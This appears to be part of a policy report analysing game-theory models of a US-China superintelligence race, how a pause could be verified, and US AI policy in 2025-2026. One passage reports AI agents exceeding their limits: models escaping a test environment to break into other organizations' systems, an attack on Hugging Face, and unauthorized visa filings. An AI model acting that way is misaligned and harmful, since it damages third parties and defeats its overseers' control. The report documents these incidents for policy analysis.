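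Lowering the winner's advantage makes a pause easier in every case. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, equal states would keep a joint pause once C reached about 0.8, instead of 1.6. More uncertainty about who will build superintelligence first, which σ measures, also helps because it makes a shortcut less likely to decide the race. Doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers the threshold to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it.

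The model also favors pausing by assuming that a state that pauses takes no risk and can still win. Its "pause" is therefore closer to careful development than to the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence. If a pause left a 5% risk of catastrophe, the turning point in the simplified version would rise from 2.3 to 3.75. People who doubt that researchers can learn much about controlling superintelligence without building it have reason to assume a higher risk.

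### Whether caution helps when the rival races

RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, has published two models about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily useful mental work people do.

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

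(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a coordination game when c is larger. For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and the cautious country wins 20% of the time, the left side is 0.3 × 60, or 18. A shared cost of 10 would lead both countries to accelerate. A shared cost of 25 would make joint caution stable.

If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a cautious country never wins, this condition gives the same turning point as the simplified version above.

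But in RAND's model, a country never stays cautious while its rival accelerates, however large the harm c is. Both countries suffer all of c even if the cautious one finishes first, so its caution makes neither country safer. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that a careful winner builds a safe AI. Their assumption seems more reasonable for loss of control, where the danger comes from the system that someone builds. RAND's fits better if the danger comes from the race itself, for example if the race leads to a war.

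Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round, earning ordinary returns from AI until one of them builds AGI. Suppose that breaking a joint slowdown leaves a country 8 better off if AGI arrives in that round, and 1 worse off if it doesn't, because cautious development earns more in the meantime. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% per round, cooperation holds, because cheating has an expected gain of 0.8 and an expected loss of 0.9. At 20%, the expected gain rises to 1.6 and the expected loss falls to 0.8, so cooperation fails. An agreement would therefore be easier to make while AGI still seems distant, and hardest to keep just before AGI arrived.

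Caution probably does not earn a country more during the race, since customers usually prefer the newest models. But both countries could earn more by being cautious together than by racing. If so, each can deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, provided that each can detect cheating.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding repeated play, preemptive strikes, or powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play helps in the other RAND model but not in this one, so countries cannot count on it. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI does become possible once the model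 includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

### Why a bigger danger may not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not make everyone stop racing. In the paper's scenario, two states are each ready to deploy AGI, and the one that deploys first takes nearly the whole prize. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. The harm from the catastrophe is therefore part of the payoff from both leading and following, so it cancels out when a state compares the two.

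Suppose AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, and there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 1,000. The state that deploys first can expect 85 − 150 − 10, or −75. The state that waits while its rival deploys can expect −150. Deploying is therefore the better choice, even though the state expects to lose from it. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region," which grows as the catastrophe gets larger. With the other figures unchanged, a state will deploy whenever AGI is worth more than about 12, but it can expect a net gain only when AGI is worth more than about 188.

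In Tan's race, waiting offers no protection. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that holds back from a first strike usually survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

Firms can be caught in the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of competitors, the companies keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

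In the model, which was built for companies, when there are few competitors, giving each one more resources can improve safety because it can invest more in both safety and performance. If the same applied to states, denying China chips might lead its developers to cut back on safety to keep up. Applying the result to states is a guess, but supporters of chip controls rarely discuss the possibility.

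Tan's result is compatible with the finding that a joint pause can be stable, because he compares only leading with following and leaves out the possibility that both states wait. He leaves it out because, he says, his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, a state whose rival races will also race, whatever the value of C. The dispute is over whether the United States and China can still each believe that the other might stop.

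Tan offers two ways to avoid a race. The first is liability, which could make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm to everyone, though no court could force the United States or China to pay. The second is to share the benefits. If the state that came second were sure of half the value, neither state would have a reason to hurry. Rivals would find it hard to arrange a binding promise to share, but it would reduce the winner's advantage, which helps in all of these models.

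### The race as a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A trust dilemma is a coordination game in which both sides prefer joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, but argue that these premises make racing a bad idea.

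Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn that a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent might start a war. It could attack the project that threatened it, or steal the results. The leader could avoid both only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the race was so close that rivals still hoped to win. But if rivals did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. Data centers of that size are nearly impossible to hide, and a close race leaves no time for safety. A technology able to defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it power over their own country, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

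Sarah Kreps disagrees about the first danger, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating development could make relations between the powers more stable.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who expect AI to bring a sudden, decisive advantage. Someone who thinks AI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, can want the United States to stay ahead without accepting any of their argument. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this more general aim was the dominant one in American politics when they wrote.

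They also value a joint pause more highly than Roussel and colleagues do, which explains much of their optimism. They assume that governments mainly want to survive, so a world in which nobody has superintelligence suits both sides well. In the simplified version above, a joint pause is worth only 0.5 because somebody still wins later. A government that valued the present balance of power at 0.9 would never want to break a joint pause, since racing alone is worth at most 0.85.

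Even so, a government has to be fairly sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if inspectors could not rule out cheating.

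In the simplified version, pausing is the better choice for each side when it thinks the chance that its rival will also pause is above 0.425 / (0.075 + 0.15C).

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 14% |

This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that a treaty could work with far from perfect checks if leaders feared a catastrophe enough. But they go too far in suggesting that rational states would probably not need enforcement. At a C of 3, each side would have to be 81% sure that the other would comply, and few American officials have that much confidence in any promise from Beijing.

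A government that thinks it is more careful than its rival also needs more confidence that the rival will pause. Tan calls this the "saviour premium." Suppose American leaders believe that an American system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese one 25%. Winning the race then looks like a way to prevent a catastrophe, and the more they fear one, the more reason they have to win. At a C of 10, the confidence they would need in a Chinese pause rises from 27% to 45%. Chinese leaders have the same problem if they believe the reverse. Warnings about AI can therefore speed up a race if each government hears them as warnings about the other side's AI.

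*Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because cooperation and carefully designed deterrence promise most of the benefits with much less risk. In the models, this holds only when cooperation is available. A government usually does better by racing if it expects its rival to race regardless.

### What leaders believe, and who decides

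These models show what follows if leaders believe C is large, but they can't estimate how large it is. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading. They cite the open letter of 2023, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several governments set up.

Nearly all of the paper's evidence about governments is from 2023 and 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The American government has since moved away from the conditions for a pause, even as public concern has grown. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

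*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey of February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. These answers don't necessarily imply a high C, since many of those people may be worried about their jobs or their children rather than extinction. But they do suggest that a government's choice to race need not reflect what its citizens want.

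All the models of states treat a country as one person with one set of preferences. Real governments contain people with different stakes. A president with two years left in office may give little weight to a disaster that would probably come later. If he gives it only a quarter of its full weight, a C of 4 becomes 1, and he faces a prisoner's dilemma while the country faces a coordination game. The people who would control a superintelligence may value winning more than everyone else does. A company that sells chips or models gains from the race whichever country wins.

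Governments also change their minds, which makes their promises harder to trust. Washington has reversed itself on chip controls, so a rival deciding whether to rely on an American pause would have to consider what the next president might do. A promise from Beijing might last longer, since the same leaders are likely to stay in power, but outsiders know less about how they decide.

The two governments could also disagree about the danger, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. Suppose American leaders put C at 4 and Chinese leaders put it at 1. The Americans would keep a pause if China did, but Chinese leaders would expect to do better by breaking it. American leaders who understood this would race from the start, even though they would prefer a joint pause. In that case, convincing only one country's public or government that superintelligence is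 dangerous would not be enough to stop the race.

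## Whether a rival would hold back too

Many opponents of a halt assume that China is racing as hard as it can and would cheat on any agreement. Outsiders cannot see Beijing's intentions, but they can look at the rules it imposes on its own companies.

### What China requires of its companies

China regulates AI services more heavily than the United States does. Under the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines state power. To check this, technical guidance from 2024 has the company test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies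 have also had to label AI-generated content with notices for users and hidden marks in the files.

China's rules on generative AI mostly control the content that models provide to the public. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could train a far more powerful system in private without breaching them.

Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to what AI systems can do. By May 2026 China had updated its rules to cover "anthropomorphic" AI and the open-source agent OpenClaw, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). A technical advisory committee had also published a candid assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models. Concordia AI, a research group, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60%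 between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results with a release in the past year, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026). If a rule required this, more than half would probably have done so.

### Two readings of China's aims

The Chinese government's main published plan for AI is about using it widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target under its "AI Plus" initiative for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. To meet that target, China needs cheap, reliable models in factories and hospitals, but it doesn't need to be the first to build superintelligence.

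Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," many of them in the technology industry.

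Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plan. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the company's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long said that he is trying to build AGI. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff argues that both countries are in an arms race that neither is willing to slow, and that safety is losing out. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) agree that neither country is ready to slow down but think the two still have plenty to discuss.

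The evidence that China isn't racing is weaker than it looks. Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which a government would hardly allow if it saw AI as a decisive weapon, but companies that trail their competitors also have a commercial reason to give their models away. And China may be concentrating on using AI widely because it has too few advanced chips to do much else.

An agreement depends on how China would act if the United States slowed down. A government that shows little interest in first place while it is seven months behind might become interested if it were two months behind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. But Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

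### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years.

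| Meeting | In writing | Only in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of the technology rivalry | Interest in AI "guardrails" and further talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Protocols for the gravest threats to follow |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | Humans take part in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" |

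CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's written account of the Beijing summit mentioned the competition over technology. In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Bessent said the next step would be to define protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

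The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments published nearly identical sentences saying they would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Americans called the subject "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the Chinese called it AI. Neither text specifies which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

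The channel also needs separate laws in each country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. California and New York require frontier developers to report incidents to the state, but no federal law requires such reports.

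Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

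The spoken promise of 2026 covers far more than the written one of 2024, but it is much vaguer. A "major" military operation is hard to identify, unlike a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

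Other governments have tried to set wider rules. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On November 23, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. None of these texts limits how fast anyone develops AI or how powerful a model may become.

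### How to check a promise

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory every year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) begins a set of warnings for AI policy with that dispute.

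Imperfect inspections could be enough to sustain a joint pause on AI. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, keeping the pause is worth 0.5 and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how much worse leaders consider a catastrophe than defeat. Suppose a cheat gets caught with probability d, early enough for the other state to join the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 0.85 − 0.425d − 0.15C. If C is 1, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 47%. Even if C is 0, an 82% chance is enough. Catching the cheat early is harder. If the lead is four to eight months, an inspector who needs half a year to find a secret project may find it too late.

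Large training runs are easier to detect than most secrets because they need so many chips and so much electricity. An H200 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would therefore take about 32,000 H200s three months. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about what 35,000 American homes use.

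Inspectors could start by counting advanced chips, since a few factories make nearly all of them. They could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers of the server. But these checks would miss smuggled chips and those acquired before the counting began, and only China can count Huawei's output. Nvidia and Huawei sold roughly 1.25 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, and the missing chips were as fast as H200s (many are slower), those 12,500 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight months.

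Visits to data centers would show whether the declared chips are there, but not what they are computing. Inspectors could meter the traffic between machines, because training one large model usually makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while serving customers requires much less traffic. Metering would miss some training, such as parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing there goes into writing the practice answers, which looks very similar to serving customers. An inspector with enough access to tell the difference might also learn how the company trains its models. As Rendall and colleagues point out, states might refuse that much monitoring even if it worked.

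The cheapest method is to make companies report large training runs. The FRONTIER Act would do this in part by requiring a report on each new model. A false report would be hard to detect without the other checks, and a computing threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H200s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If developers learned to get the same result with a tenth of the computing, the cluster would need under ten months. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, inspections can enforce a limit for some years, but not permanently.

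Researchers anywhere can test open-weight models against an agreed standard without entering anyone's data center. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) therefore proposes that the two countries begin cooperating on these models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite one such test, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. This method can't check models that companies keep private, which are the kind a secret race would produce.

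### A deal that the follower might accept

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal that, unlike a joint pause, requires only the follower to stop. The follower gives up research that could lead to "transformative" AI, a breakthrough that would change the relationship between the states. In return, the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

In the model, doing research in a given period lowers a state's payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. Any new discovery by the leader could be the breakthrough, after which the winner gains and the loser is harmed in every later period. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the follower stops research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research,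 both go back to racing.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, accidents reduce each state's expected payoff by 0.5 per period in a race. Under the pact, only the leader does research, so the expected loss falls to 0.25. The follower also saves its research cost of 1, while the leader gives up 0.45 in every later period for each discovery it shares. Whether both accept depends on the size of the gap between them.

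| How far behind the follower is | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | keeps the pact | prefers to race |
| 2 discoveries | keeps the pact | keeps the pact |
| 3 or more | stops sharing | keeps the pact |

Sharing can keep a follower from racing only when the follower is a moderate distance behind the leader, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A closer follower has too good a chance of winning to give it up, and the leader has little reason to keep sharing with one too far behind to be a threat. The effect appears when ordinary AI advances are worth a moderate amount. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind drops out on its own, and if they are worth a great deal, the two race at any gap.

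Surprisingly, the pact works only if the stakes are high. In the example, the loser suffers a loss of 4 per period after the breakthrough. If that loss were only 1, the leader would not fear losing enough to share anything, whatever the gap.

The leader could instead pay the follower not to compete. In some of Stafford and Trager's cases, both payment and sharing knowledge work, and in some only payment does. In others only sharing works, because the leader's advantage would grow while the follower stood still, until the leader had no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to threaten a return to the race. For some values in the model, the pact holds even if the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research, because such research is costly and an accident would expose it.

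Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical case. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons objected until the treaty also promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Alliances explain part of that gap, and some research finds that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely.

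The pact would be hard to apply to the United States and China. Nobody knows whether a gap of four to eight months corresponds to one, two or three discoveries in the model. China would have to accept that the United States would get the breakthrough first, which would be hard if it expected the breakthrough to bring American dominance. The model also assumes that accidents come from ordinary research and that the breakthrough carries no risk of losing control. A pact could therefore end the race while the leader went on to build the most dangerous system. Stafford and Trager concede that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

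American policy has also moved away from sharing AI technology in exchange for Chinese restraint. Stafford and Trager count relaxing export controls as a form of sharing, so the licenses for H200 chips could have been the American side of such a bargain. But none of the license conditions required China to hold back on anything. According to VOA, Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead. If Chinese developers can already learn from American models by distillation, the United States has less left to offer.

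### What a joint limit still lacks

A joint limit would need a quantity that both sides can measure, such as the computing power used in one training run or the share of its chips that a company uses for research. It would also need a procedure for lowering the limit as methods improve. The September dialogue could negotiate such a limit, but its written purpose is only to exchange views.

Each government would then need the power to enforce the limit at home. Congress would have to pass a law before Washington could cap an American company's training. Beijing could presumably order its companies to stop, but it would have to extend its rules to models that never reach the public and show foreigners that the companies had complied.

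Neither the United States nor China has offered an inventory of its chips or let the other's inspectors into its data centers. Inspectors would also need access to data centers in countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies have rented chips, so an agreement between the two governments would not be enough.

The two governments would also have to keep the limit separate from their trade disputes, and so far they haven't kept the talks separate. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The United States may have had good reasons for that rule, but Chinese officials who already suspected that safety was a pretext had little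 reason to change their minds.

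## How Washington and Brussels decided in 2025 and 2026

A government that cannot bind its own companies has little to offer a rival in talks about joint limits. Washington spent much of 2026 deciding whether to impose binding rules on its companies, while Brussels, which had adopted such rules in 2024, was deciding which ones to postpone. Officials in both places worried about foreign competition but also had other reasons for their decisions.

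### A model that could hack

The Trump administration added few rules for American developers in 2025. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Mythos Preview, to the public because of how well it could find and exploit security holes. Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners through a program called Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

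Prairie Public's radio report *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* names this announcement as a main reason the White House came to support some safety measures. The administration's first move, on April 30, was to block Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. Officials also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a planned executive order about testing models before release. An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the testing mandatory.

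One company's account of what its own model could do changed more minds in the administration than years of general warnings had, probably in part because the danger was so specific. The order that followed uses only a model's hacking ability to decide whether it qualifies for early testing, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

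### From 90 days to 30

By May the draft made participation voluntary. A developer could ask the government whether its model was powerful enough to be covered, and could then give officials access for up to 90 days before release. The draft already had the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. Much of the rest was instructions for agencies to strengthen their own networks. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered the draft about the mildest response a serious government could make.

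Some of Trump's supporters wanted much more. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA figures urged him to require testing of advanced models.

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a ceremony the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had spoken with Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump gave reporters the same reason for canceling.

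People close to the decision gave Axios other reasons. One said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers" had wanted the order. Another asked why the Treasury Department would lead the work on security flaws, which the cybersecurity agency and the federal standards institute usually handle. This source also asked whether a company could still let allied governments test a model during the 90 days.

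The worry about China was weak, since delaying a model's release does not stop a company from developing its next one. The delay would mainly have caused participating companies to lose sales to competitors that refused to take part, most of which are American. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that this would be a real loss, and they cite a more practical objection from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank. Chilson pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, and that CAISI, the government's testing center, might not have had the staff to review that many.

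Trump signed the order twelve days after the canceled ceremony. According to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published in May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. The signed version cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

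The fight over China in May seems to have cut 60 days from a delay that any company could already refuse. The much larger retreat, from mandatory to voluntary testing, had come earlier.

The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also differs from many news reports. The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, not before it releases the model to the public. Just Security points out that those partners could then have the model to themselves indefinitely. The government helps choose the partners, so a voluntary program could still give officials a say in who gets the best models first.

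Londono, of the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this power against companies that had quarreled with the administration. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued.

After the cancellation, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that a White House without a settled process would still intervene with AI companies, but through back channels and one case at a time, and would probably overreach in an emergency. The two-week ban on Anthropic's models in June fits that prediction. Trump had signed the order by the start of that month, but agencies had 60 days to design the testing framework, so it was probably not ready.

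### Break-ins and a promise

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July was one of several such incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website while the company was testing them.

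WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes how members of both parties responded with bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned one that would permanently ban superintelligence. A Democrat and a Republican in the House wanted the federal standards institute to write guidelines for tracking AI agents. On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax."

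Two days later Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring developers to build a kill switch into advanced models. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. As News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports it, Paul thought the mandate was too open-ended, and his case had nothing to do with China. He asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch in software that analyzes prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan study committee instead, and Kennedy turned it down because it would cause more delay.

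Other senators were negotiating a broader bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a mid-September draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

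The House was moving slowly too. Its science committee had approved 11 bills taken from the draft Great American AI Act, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was in another committee and had not yet had a hearing.

On the day Everett and Gold published their report, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They committed to four layers of checks:

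- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

Public companies check their accounts in much the same way, but the law punishes them for skipping a financial audit, while the Accord has no penalties. Its text also doesn't specify who picks the outside auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

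Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. A Republican objection blocked it as the Accord was being announced, and Warner promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The White House did follow up. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On December 3 officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The auditors could therefore start work a month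 before the companies have settled those standards.

### What the election changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. AI was a newly prominent issue in the campaign, but voters mostly heard about its effects on their own lives. Candidates in both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale.

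About six in ten Americans support limiting how many new data centers companies can build, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). A bill meant to make large power users pay for grid upgrades passed the House 417 to 3, but on September 30 it fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate because most Democrats thought it was too weak. It would only have required state regulators to consider a new standard.

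According to an analysis in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, AI probably decided few races beyond some local ones. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored safety rules did well, so politicians may have concluded that supporting regulation is less risky than they had thought. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, but Trump would still have to sign it.

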